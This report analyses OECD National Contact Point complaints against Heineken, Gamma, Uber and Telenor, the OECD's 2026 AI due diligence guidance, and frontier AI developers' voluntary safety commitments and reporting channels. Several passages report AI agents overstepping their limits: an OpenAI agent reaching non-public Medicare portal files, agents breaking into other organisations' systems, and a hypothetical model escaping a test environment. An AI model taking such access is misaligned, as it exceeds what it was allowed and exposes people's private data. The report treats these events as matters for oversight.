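A complaint against Heineken, the Dutch brewer, led to both payment and a change of policy. In December 2015, 168 former workers of Bralima, its subsidiary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, complained to the Dutch NCP. Bralima had dismissed them from its operations in Bukavu between 1999 and 2003, during a war in which rebels controlled the city. The workers alleged that the company had co-operated with the rebels over the dismissals and had not paid them what it owed.

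The Congo does not adhere to the Guidelines, so the workers had no NCP at home. The Dutch NCP accepted the complaint and arranged mediation, and in August 2017 it announced that the parties had reached an agreement. The agreement is confidential. Press reports put the compensation at about €1.1 million, which would be roughly €6,500 per worker. Heineken also agreed to improve its policy for doing business in volatile and conflict-affected countries.

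The procedure took about 20 months, longer than the target but well below today's average. The complainants themselves received compensation, unlike in agreements such as Lombard Odier's. The complaint probably made a difference, because the workers had gone without this money for more than 12 years before they filed it. But Heineken also faced pressure from a critical book about its business in Africa, which the Dutch journalist Olivier van Beemen published at around the same time.

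The former Sominki workers who complained about Banro had a similar claim but, as far as the Canadian NCP's follow-up shows, received no payment. Heineken was profitable, owned a well-known brand and controlled the subsidiary that had dismissed the workers. Banro was running out of money, and the workers who complained about it had been employed by another company, which was by then in liquidation. The Dutch NCP also offered mediation, which the Canadian one did not, but by 2018 even a very good mediator could not have obtained much from Banro.

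Heineken's case therefore shows what the procedure can do under good conditions. The complainants were a group of known size, and their claim could be expressed as a sum of money, which helped. A village whose river has been ruined by pollution would find it much harder to agree on a figure or on who should receive it.

### What would have happened without a complaint

Academic work on NCPs has mostly examined the complaints themselves. In a 2015 Harvard Kennedy School working paper, John Ruggie, who drafted the UN Guiding Principles, and Tamaryn Nelson reviewed the use of the human rights chapter. They considered the chapter an important advance but found that NCPs varied widely in how well they applied it. Their finding agrees with OECD Watch's later judgement and the OECD's own concern about functional equivalence.

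A review of complaints cannot establish how much they achieved without information on what the companies would have done if nobody had complained. Neither the OECD's statistics nor OECD Watch's database contains this information, because both record cases only from the point when somebody files a complaint.

Almost half of the cases closed in 2023 involved other proceedings, which makes it harder to tell what the complaint itself achieved. A company that paid compensation may have done so because of a lawsuit. The figures can also understate a complaint's effect. A company might refuse mediation, so that the case counts as a failure, and then quietly correct the practice to avoid a second complaint.

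Comparing companies that have faced complaints with companies that have not would not help much, because NGOs tend to target large companies with serious problems and brands that attract attention. Such companies would probably have worse records than others even if every complaint had improved their conduct.

It would be better to compare complaints that an NCP narrowly accepted with similar ones that it narrowly rejected. If the complainants in the first group were clearly better off a few years later, that would suggest the procedure had helped. With 56 complaints closed in a year, spread over many industries and countries, there may be too few similar pairs to compare. Researchers would also have to find out what happened to the rejected complainants, because NCPs follow up only on agreements and recommendations.

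The effect on companies that nobody has complained about is even harder to measure. Some may do more careful due diligence because they or their lawyers have read about the Bonsucro or Shein complaints. If many companies did this, the Guidelines could prevent far more harm than complaints remedy. But over half of NCPs received two or fewer complaints between 2023 and 2025, so most companies in those countries have had little reason to expect one.

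## Complaints about technology companies and the OECD's guidance on AI

Technology companies have more reason than most to expect a complaint. In 2025, NCPs received 13 complaints about the information and communication sector, which ranked third behind manufacturing (21) and finance (15) and displaced mining from the top three. The 13 were about 11% of the year's complaints, nearly double the sector's average share since 2011, according to the OECD. The surge in complaints from individuals, who filed most of the 2025 complaints, probably doesn't explain the sector's larger share, because individuals complained about much the same industries as NGOs and trade unions.

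The sector includes telephone companies, social media and AI developers, and the OECD also puts Uber in it. The total therefore doesn't show how many of the 13 complaints, if any, were about a company that builds AI models. One of the 13 was the first complaint the Egyptian NCP ever received. An individual filed it, raising due diligence, human rights and employment issues at a company operating in Egypt.

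Two technology cases that NCPs closed in 2025 are more informative. One was about software that blocks workers' accounts, and the other about a telephone company that held data a military government wanted. Both complaints date from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, but similar disputes could easily arise over AI.

### Gamma and surveillance software

In February 2013, Privacy International and other human rights groups complained to the UK NCP about Gamma International, a British company associated with FinFisher, a program for secretly monitoring phones and computers. They alleged that Gamma had supplied the program to Bahrain and that the authorities there had used it against activists.

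In its final statement, dated December 2014, the UK NCP found that Gamma's approach to human rights fell short of the Guidelines, including on due diligence. It did not establish that Gamma had made the alleged sale to Bahrain that led to the complaint. An NCP can judge a company's policies from what the company has or hasn't published, but it needs the company's own records to find out who bought a program and what they did with it.

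### Uber and the deactivation of drivers

On 6 April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW), a federation of more than 20 drivers' organisations, complained to the Dutch NCP about Uber. The federation had spent over eight months recording testimony from members of seven affiliates. It alleged that Uber had not done adequate due diligence on drivers' earnings, hours, health and safety, or on its blocking and deactivation of their accounts. The drivers worked in Costa Rica, India, Nigeria, Panama, South Africa, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. IAATW wanted a framework agreement that would commit Uber to due diligence and give IAATW a role in it.

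The Dutch NCP took the Uber case, although Uber's headquarters are in San Francisco, after consulting its American, British and Costa Rican counterparts, which agreed that it should. The OECD gives two reasons: a Dutch subsidiary, Uber B.V., signed the contracts with drivers in at least several of the countries, and Uber had chosen the Netherlands as the place for arbitration over those contracts. An American technology company can thus come before a European NCP because of how it has arranged its contracts.

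The NCP accepted the complaint in 2022, and both sides accepted its offer of good offices, but they never agreed on the terms of reference for mediation and disagree about whose fault that was. In IAATW's *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025), the federation's president says that Uber would not take part and instead signed "secret contracts" with other unions. *Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed* (Van der Neut, 2025), a commentary by a labour lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, attributes the failure to a lack of trust between the parties. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can accept an offer of mediation without giving anything up and then stall over the terms.

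On 21 May 2025 the NCP published its final statement, with three findings against Uber:

- **Earnings.** There was a significant risk that drivers earned less than a living wage, and Uber had not done the due diligence this called for.
- **Deactivation.** Uber's practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and access to an effective way of complaining, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and the alleged racial bias.
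- **Engagement.** Uber did not involve drivers and their representatives enough in decisions that affected them.

Uber treats its drivers as self-employed, and courts in several countries have had to decide whether they are really employees. The NCP had no mandate to decide this and did not need to, because the Guidelines say companies should do due diligence on risks to workers whatever contract they have. Van der Neut believes this was the first time an NCP had found, in such detail, that a company breached the Guidelines in its treatment of self-employed people. The drivers' status remains hard to settle in court, but the NCP's findings do not depend on court rulings about it. In January 2026, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected blanket employee status for drivers in a dispute between Uber and the Dutch union FNV.

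The NCP recommended that Uber tell drivers clearly how it expects them to behave and why it might deactivate them, and that it give them a legitimate procedure for appealing. These recommendations would suit many automated decisions, including a bank's refusal of a loan or an AI company's suspension of a user. The finding on deactivation concerned the risk of discrimination and the lack of safeguards, so the NCP, which cannot demand source code, did not have to inspect Uber's software or prove that Uber had wrongly blocked a particular driver. This made the case manageable for the NCP, but it also meant that no driver got an account back.

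### The same practice before a data protection authority

A regulator was examining Uber's deactivations at the same time. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. It found that Uber's system had, without any human involvement, suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently deactivated others for low ratings.

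Uber plans to appeal against what it calls a "disproportionate fine" over historic practices, according to Gilbert (2026) in *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority*. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivation, according to a report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site.

The NCP took 49 months and the regulator about six years, so soft law was faster here, though both were slow. The regulator had the power to find out whether a human had reviewed the decisions and to impose a large fine based on what it found. But the fine concerned incidents in Europe between 2018 and 2022, whereas the NCP's findings also covered earnings, which are outside data protection law, and drivers in countries such as Nigeria and Costa Rica.

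Van der Neut lists several ways in which the NCP's statement could still affect Uber. It could damage the company's reputation or count against it in sustainability audits. Drivers could use it in negotiations, and a court could use it to decide what an open legal standard, such as a duty of care, requires. The use in court is probably the most important, because it would let a non-binding finding influence a binding judgment, but it depends on somebody bringing a suitable case. The NCP planned to follow up in May 2026, a year after its statement.

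The Dutch NCP had criticised another platform company before Uber. In 2023 it found that Just Eat Takeaway.com, a food delivery company, should have engaged with an Israeli trade union over alleged labour rights violations at its subsidiary in Israel. The complaint was an ordinary labour dispute, as many complaints about technology companies are likely to be.

### Telenor and its customers' data in Myanmar

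Telenor, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the military seized power on 1 February 2021. On 8 July it announced that it would sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. The sale would include records of whom its customers had called, when and from where.

On 27 July SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, complained to the Norwegian NCP on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar. The groups stayed anonymous for their safety, though the NCP saw the list. They alleged that Telenor had not done proper due diligence on the sale, had not consulted the people at risk and had not been open about its decision.

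The NCP accepted the complaint in two months, faster than the target, but the procedure then stalled. Telenor agreed to mediation but asked to postpone it until its staff had left Myanmar safely. In December 2021 the complainants asked whether they could be confident that Telenor would not hand over any user data while the case was open. The NCP left the question to the mediators. Telenor completed the sale in March 2022, and formal mediation began in Stockholm that June.

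By then it was too late to prevent the transfer the complaint was about. Unlike a court, which can issue an injunction, an NCP cannot order a company to wait, so this NCP could only keep telling Telenor that the matter was urgent. An NCP would have the same limitation if someone filed a complaint to stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous model.

The mediation led to a memorandum, which the parties made public in October 2022. In it, they agreed that every way of selling the business had carried severe risks for customers and employees. Telenor agreed to pay for an independent study of digital surveillance risks in Myanmar, which appeared in April 2024. The parties also agreed to explore a fund to help people whose data put them in danger.

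The two sides disagreed over this fund. The complainants wanted it to pay for secure communications and emergency grants, and asked Telenor for $180 million, or $10 per former customer, which was well over what Telenor had received for the whole business. Telenor thought the fund should only raise awareness of digital risks, and said the complainants were adding demands the memorandum did not contain. The last mediation session, planned for spring 2024, never took place.

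### What the Norwegian NCP found

According to the Norwegian NCP's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (11 December 2025), governments had asked Telenor for historical customer data since it entered the country, often for legitimate criminal investigations. Requests rose from 70 in 2019 to 153 in 2021. Telenor complied with 86% of them in 2019 and with all of them after the coup. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that the post-coup requests covered about 1,300 customers. Telenor refused to switch on equipment for listening to calls in real time, but it had already installed and tested the equipment, which passed to the buyers with the rest of the business.

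Telenor defended its choices by pointing to the danger for its 734 employees in Myanmar. It said that staff who deleted the data could have faced execution without trial. The NCP did not dispute that the danger was serious, but objected mainly to Telenor's rule that employees' safety always came first. It thought the risk to staff was unlikely to outweigh the risk to customers in every case, and found that the company should have weighed the two as circumstances changed.

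The NCP also faulted Telenor on three decisions around the sale:

- Before the coup, it had not planned for a return to full military rule or for how it might leave the country.
- By November 2021 it was publicly known that the junta would insist on a local majority owner. The eventual partner had close ties to the military. Telenor checked the partner's background but did not reassess the risks of the sale to its customers.
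- Its contract with M1 Group did not require the buyer to have any particular human rights policies.

The first of these matters most for AI. The NCP criticised Telenor for failing to prepare for an event that it considered foreseeable from Myanmar's recent history. If other NCPs reason the same way, a developer could breach the Guidelines by having no plan for a serious risk that it knew about, even if it handled the resulting crisis as well as it could.

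The evidence had gaps. Telenor withheld its risk assessments because it thought that sharing them would endanger people. The NCP never saw them because it would not accept documents that it could not pass on to the complainants. The one human rights assessment it did receive dealt with abandoning the business or letting it go insolvent, neither of which Telenor did. The NCP concluded that Telenor had made no effort to protect customers from the data-sharing, partly because it had seen no evidence of any. It is reasonable to hold missing evidence against a company that withheld it, but this is hard on companies with good reasons for secrecy.

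The NCP also could not investigate whether the data had led to particular arrests, but it thought it "probable" that the data could have been "part of a puzzle" that helped the junta identify people. Telenor (2025) responded that it disagreed with several of the conclusions, and noted that the NCP had placed the main responsibility for the abuses on the junta.

The NCP recommended that Telenor keep working on the relief fund and help finance it, but named no amount. OECD Watch lists the complaint's outcome as "no resolution" and says the case shows that companies should plan a responsible exit before they enter a high-risk country.

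In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit, supported by SOMO, filed a class action in Norway on behalf of former Telenor customers, seeking €9,000 for each customer whose data Telenor had shared. The plaintiffs know of at least 1,253 affected phone numbers, which would bring the claim to about €11 million. The OECD complaint may have helped the lawsuit by making facts public, though NRK's reporters uncovered much of the detail. According to SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale*, a committee of the Norwegian parliament was also moving towards an inquiry into the government's role, which the NCP's findings could inform.

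### The OECD's guidance on AI

Although the recommendations in the 2024 surveillance study came after the events, the Norwegian NCP judged Telenor partly against them, using them to illustrate what a company in Telenor's position could do. An NCP that receives a complaint about AI can now use a more authoritative source, the OECD's Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, released on 19 February 2026 at a summit in India. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from the Australian NCP, calls it the most comprehensive guidance of its kind.

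The guidance adds no new rules. It explains how companies can apply the Guidelines, along with the OECD's AI Principles, when they develop or use AI. OECD Watch describes three groups of companies that it covers:

1. suppliers of what AI systems are made from, including finance, hardware, data, code and algorithms;
2. companies that design, develop and deploy AI systems; and
3. companies and institutions that use them, such as banks, manufacturers, hospitals and universities.

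A complaint about an AI system could therefore be made against the company that trained the model, the investor that funded it or the hospital that relied on it. How much each should do would depend on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or was only linked to it.

The OECD keeps the six due diligence measures from the Guidelines and gives practical examples for each, which it does not intend as a checklist. As an illustration (not one of the OECD's), a company that sells software for screening job applicants might take the six steps like this:

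1. It adopts a policy against discrimination and decides who can stop a release.
2. It tests whether the software rejects women or older applicants more often, and asks applicants' groups what problems they have seen.
3. It corrects the fault, or stops selling the product until it can.
4. It checks the results again once employers are using the software.
5. It publishes what it found and what it changed.
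6. It helps applicants whom the software wrongly rejected to get a fresh decision.

Many AI companies already follow another framework, such as the EU's AI Act or the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute. The OECD begins each of its six steps with a guide to the matching provisions in such frameworks, and says that a company that applies them properly will already meet many of its expectations. It sees the main gaps in how they treat consultation and remediation, which is the last step. Another difference is that the OECD says a company should also look at harm connected with its business partners.

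#### Remediation and complaint channels

The OECD applies the Guidelines' ordinary rule on remediation, so a company that is only linked to a harm does not have to provide a remedy itself. The guidance could make the most difference to somebody harmed by an AI system through its provisions on remedy, because the other frameworks are weaker in that area.

The Guidelines also cover companies' own complaint channels. In the 2023 text, reproduced in OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. IV Paragraph 51*, governments recommend that companies set up or take part in processes that make remediation possible. A company's own channel can do this effectively if it meets criteria such as legitimacy, accessibility and predictability. An email address that nobody has to answer would be unlikely to meet them. If an AI developer offers no suitable channel, a complainant can raise that with an NCP as a separate issue,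 as the drivers did with Uber.

#### Severe risks

The guidance's glossary distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. In an incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, failure to respect human rights, and damage to property or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. If an advanced model broke out of a test environment but did no damage, that would probably be a hazard.

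The OECD's concept of risk includes both actual and potential harm. This matters for the most capable models because the worst outcomes people fear from them have not happened, and a complaint procedure that required actual harm could not help prevent them. Severity counts as well as likelihood, so a developer should not ignore a catastrophic risk just because it is improbable. The definitions set no probability below which a company may disregard a possible catastrophe. For incident response, the OECD refers readers to a research paper on how developers of frontier models can correct or withdraw a system after release.

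#### OECD Watch's criticism

OECD Watch and its allies lobbied for stronger guidance for two years and were disappointed with the result. They object that the guidance doesn't list the many harms AI can do to people, workers, the environment and competition, or give detailed examples. They also say it overlooks that governments use AI and could abuse it, and that it hints at the gaps in other standards without naming them.

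The objection about governments is well founded. Telenor's customers were in danger because a government wanted their data, and an AI company that stores millions of private conversations could receive the same kind of demand. The lack of a list of harms in the AI guidance is a smaller problem for an NCP complaint, because the Guidelines' own chapters already cover most of those harms. Examples would still help, since a part-time official with no technical training would find it easier to accept a complaint that resembled one.

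OECD Watch nevertheless recommends that campaigners use the guidance in complaints. The OECD planned to add an online tool in mid-2026, and OECD Watch wants the tool to address the most serious risks and the leading types of company.

### The US contact point and developers in China

Most of the best-known frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have their headquarters in the United States. The US NCP, which is part of the State Department, would therefore have a claim to lead on most complaints about them. According to the OECD, it received 16% of all complaints from 2023 to 2025, more than any other NCP, while the UK received 10%. The OECD still counted it among the 52 NCPs in a report published in 2026, and recorded that it had organised two to four promotional events the year before.

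The US NCP has long had a policy of not determining whether companies have breached the OECD Guidelines. It only offers mediation and makes recommendations. A developer that declined to take part would risk a public statement that it had declined, and perhaps some recommendations. The US NCP would have been unlikely to make findings like the Dutch and Norwegian ones against Uber and Telenor.

Complainants may be able to get around this through Ireland, because OpenAI's terms of use for Europe name an Irish company as the party that contracts with users there. The Irish NCP could lead on a complaint from European users about how OpenAI treats them, by the same reasoning that sent the Uber case to the Dutch NCP. The argument would be weaker for a complaint about how OpenAI trains or tests its models, because the company presumably makes those decisions in San Francisco.

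China, where DeepSeek and several other leading developers are based, does not adhere to the Guidelines and has no NCP. A complaint about a Chinese developer could go only to an adherent country where the company operates, as the one about Shein did in France. Complaints about companies based outside the adherent countries are still uncommon, but they made up 9% of those that NCPs closed in 2025, compared with none in 2024 and 5% in 2023. Shein clearly operated in France because it sold clothes directly to shoppers there. But if a Chinese developer publishes a model for anyone to download and has no office or paying customers in Europe, an NCP might well decide that it does not operate there.

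### A hypothetical complaint: OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A hypothetical complaint by an Australian patients' organisation could ask that OpenAI explain what the agent opened, delete any copies and let outsiders check its controls.

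The organisation could complain to the NCP in Australia, where the access had its effect, or in the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The general rule favours Australia, but in practice the headquarters NCP usually leads. OpenAI could argue that the complaint was about how it controls its agents, which is a matter for headquarters. The patients would do better to file in Australia, because the NCP that receives a complaint has the final say on which one leads if the two NCPs cannot agree. An independent examiner would then handle the complaint, and could investigate if mediation failed.

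The 2023 text would cover the whole complaint, since the access took place after its adoption. The most obvious chapters to cite would be the one on general policies, which contains due diligence provisions, and the one on science and technology. The human rights chapter would apply if the files contained information about patients, because patients have a right to privacy. If the files contained only technical documents, the complaint would have to rest on the risk of something worse, and the access would look more like a hazard than an incident. The consumer chapter would be a poor fit, since the patients had not bought anything from OpenAI.

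OpenAI's responsibility would also depend on who was running the agent. If OpenAI was running it in training or tests, its own activity would have caused the access. If a customer had given the agent its task, the NCP would have to consider whether OpenAI had contributed, for instance by releasing the agent when it should have known that the agent might get past access controls. The complaint would probably pass the initial assessment in either case.

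Official inquiries into the same access would make the Medicare complaint harder to resolve but would not bar it. The Norwegian NCP faced a similar problem in October 2025, when Telenor asked it to wait for the threatened lawsuit. The NCP refused, reasoning that it was applying the Guidelines and not the law, that its recommendations concerned future conduct while the lawsuit was about compensation, and that it had almost finished. The first two arguments would also work for the Medicare complaint, but the third would not, because the inquiries would be under way from the start.

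OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise it to say little in mediation while investigators were asking about the same events. Nearly all the evidence would be in the agent's logs, which the company would hold and the NCP could not demand. Some of that evidence, such as a description of the weakness that let the agent in, might also be unsafe to share with the complainants. An NCP that followed Norway's practice would then have to proceed without it.

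The inquiries could also help the patients, because an official investigator can often compel a company to produce records, and a published report would give the patients facts they could not obtain through the NCP. The NCP could let the investigators establish what happened and immediately start mediation on what OpenAI should do differently. If it suspended the case instead, the patients might wait a long time. Even without a suspension, a complaint filed in July 2026 that took the average 29 months would end in December 2028, and by then OpenAI would almost certainly have replaced the agent.

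## What frontier AI developers have promised and where a breach can be reported

The hypothetical complaint about the Medicare portal would allege that OpenAI had not followed the Guidelines, which governments wrote for companies of every kind. Developers of the most capable AI models have also made their own promises, some of them much more specific. A developer may have promised to run certain tests before a release, to publish the results, or to hold back a model that it cannot make safe.

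### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, such as Mistral AI, G42 and Zhipu. More companies have since joined, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

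The easiest clause to check is the promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to include thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise is more important, but outsiders can hardly check it, because each company sets its own thresholds and runs most of the tests itself.

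The commitments contain no complaint procedure. The companies agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report "issues and vulnerabilities", and a company can meet this commitment by paying people who discover security flaws. They also agreed to explain how, if at all, the public and civil society take part in assessing risks.

Governments did not offer a procedure either. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". A month earlier, Politico had reported that three of four developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to at the previous summit.

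### The G7 code and the OECD's questionnaire

In October 2023, the G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima Process. It lists 11 actions, such as testing for risks, reporting incidents and publishing what each significant new model can and cannot do. Publication is the easiest of these to check, because anyone can see whether the report on a new model is public.

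In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire describing practices such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but the companies report on themselves and the OECD does not audit their answers. Although the OECD also co-ordinates the NCPs, it did not give the questionnaire a complaint procedure like theirs, so a reader who believes an answer is false cannot challenge it within the framework.

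### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

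Developers of the most capable models promise to send a safety framework and a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. These clauses are precise, but usually only the AI Office can check whether developers follow them, because developers need to publish summaries only when this is necessary to deal with the risks.

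The code contains one complaint procedure, in its copyright chapter. Signatories must name a contact point and let rightsholders, such as an illustrator whose pictures were used in training, submit complaints electronically. They must deal with these diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. The safety chapter has no equivalent, so a hospital that thinks a developer skipped a safety test cannot use the code to complain to the developer.

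### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the Trump administration now prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out its four layers:

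1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking and for biological and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor that assesses the controls; and
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the team's and the auditor's reports.

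It is easy to check that a company has an auditor and a committee if it names them, but much harder to judge how good the audit is. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set a common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees this as a loophole and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules, but her concern is reasonable. A developer that chooses its own auditor and helps write the standards could make the audit very easy to pass.

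None of the four layers gives employees or outsiders somewhere to complain. Crowell & Moring also notes that the accord does not call for legislation now, saying only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

The government has since shown some interest in enforcement. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Jay Clayton, who heads a federal task force on AI, wants the commitments to lead to action and is considering mandatory incident reporting. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the task force has also called reporting and remedying incidents a national security duty, but found no mention of how the government would monitor compliance or punish violations. In either case, companies would report to the government, so someone who knew of an incident that a company had concealed would need another way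 to report it.

### Companies' own frameworks, and Anthropic's pledge to pause

Most of the detailed promises are in the safety frameworks that individual companies publish. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sorts models by how much they could contribute to severe harm and requires safeguards once a model reaches the "High" level. The frameworks mainly provide for internal review. Anthropic's policy has allowed staff to report suspected breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the policy, but customers and the public have no such right.

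A company can also rewrite its framework. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

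Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that no company acting alone could meet some of the requirements for the most advanced models. In place of the pledge, it committed to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It presents these goals as targets on which it will report progress, and missing one would not breach the policy.

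Anthropic made the change openly, and the argument about competitors is serious. But the company had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. Outsiders who had relied on the pledge had no say in its removal.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its promises depend on what its rivals do. In April 2025, it added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

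The Guidelines are much harder to weaken, because governments must agree to any change by consensus and companies have no vote. NCPs also judge conduct by the text that applied when it took place, as the UK NCP did with British Airways. Similarly, if somebody had the job of judging breaches of a company's framework, a later edition would not excuse an earlier breach.

### What studies of the promises have found

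The Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework required only a document. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frameworks at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, rates the quality of those 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practice from all 12 would have reached only 52%. The scores do not measure whether companies kept their promises, since a company could follow a weak framework perfectly.

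Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They examined eight earlier commitments to the Biden administration, which 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple made in July 2024. Using a detailed scoring scheme, they graded each company on what it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was about 53%. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

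A company can score zero on this scale because it did nothing or because it did a lot and published none of it. Companies have some reason not to disclose their security work, so the 17% probably understates what they do. The study is stronger evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether companies keep their commitments than that companies break them.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had a panel of outside experts grade eight developers on 35 indicators for the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The index covers safety practice generally, including matters on which a company may have made no promises.

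An NCP can ask a company for an explanation and publish a reasoned view of its conduct. These researchers had no official standing to do either, and a company could ignore a low score.

### Where a breach can be reported

No authority accepts complaints about AI safety promises as such, but several accept complaints or reports about breaches of the law, and a broken promise may fall within their remit.

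| Where to report | Who may use it | What it covers | Does the person get an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Unfair or deceptive practices, including false safety claims | Not guaranteed |
| California Attorney General | Anyone | Breaches of state law, including SB 53 | Not guaranteed |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | Not guaranteed |
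| Large developers' internal channels under SB 53 | Employees who work on severe risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Monthly updates |
| EU AI Office, complaints | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | Breaches of the AI Act by the model's provider | Not guaranteed |
| EU AI Office, alerts | The Act's scientific panel | Risks from general-purpose models | The panel is an adviser, not a complainant |
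| EU AI Office, whistleblower tool | People who work with a model provider | Breaches of the AI Act | Progress updates |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Anyone | Breaches of the AI Act, mainly by AI systems | Not guaranteed |

#### The Federal Trade Commission and EPIC's complaint

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and could treat a broken safety promise the same way if the promise misled consumers. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, but it does not resolve individual disputes and need not tell complainants what it has decided.

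The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, used this route on 29 October 2024. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) alleged that OpenAI had released products without showing that they met recognised standards for responsible AI. EPIC asked the FTC to investigate, obtain an injunction, require ongoing testing and seek the deletion of data and models that OpenAI had obtained improperly.

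One of the standards was the OECD AI Principles, recommendations that the United States has endorsed. EPIC argued that they are "established public policies" under the FTC Act. The Act lets the FTC consider such policies as evidence that a practice is unfair, although they cannot be the main basis for its decision. Soft law can therefore support a case before an agency with enforcement powers, but it can also be withdrawn. EPIC also relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked three months later.

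In 2026 the FTC opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It sent the first two legally binding demands for information on 14 October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials. Both outlets link the demands to this year's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and neither mentions EPIC. EPIC's complaint may have influenced the FTC, but the incidents are a much more likely cause.

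The FTC can demand documents that an NCP could only request. But EPIC has no part in the investigation and no right to see what the companies hand over. An NCP would at least have had to publish a decision on EPIC's complaint.

#### State attorneys general and private lawsuits

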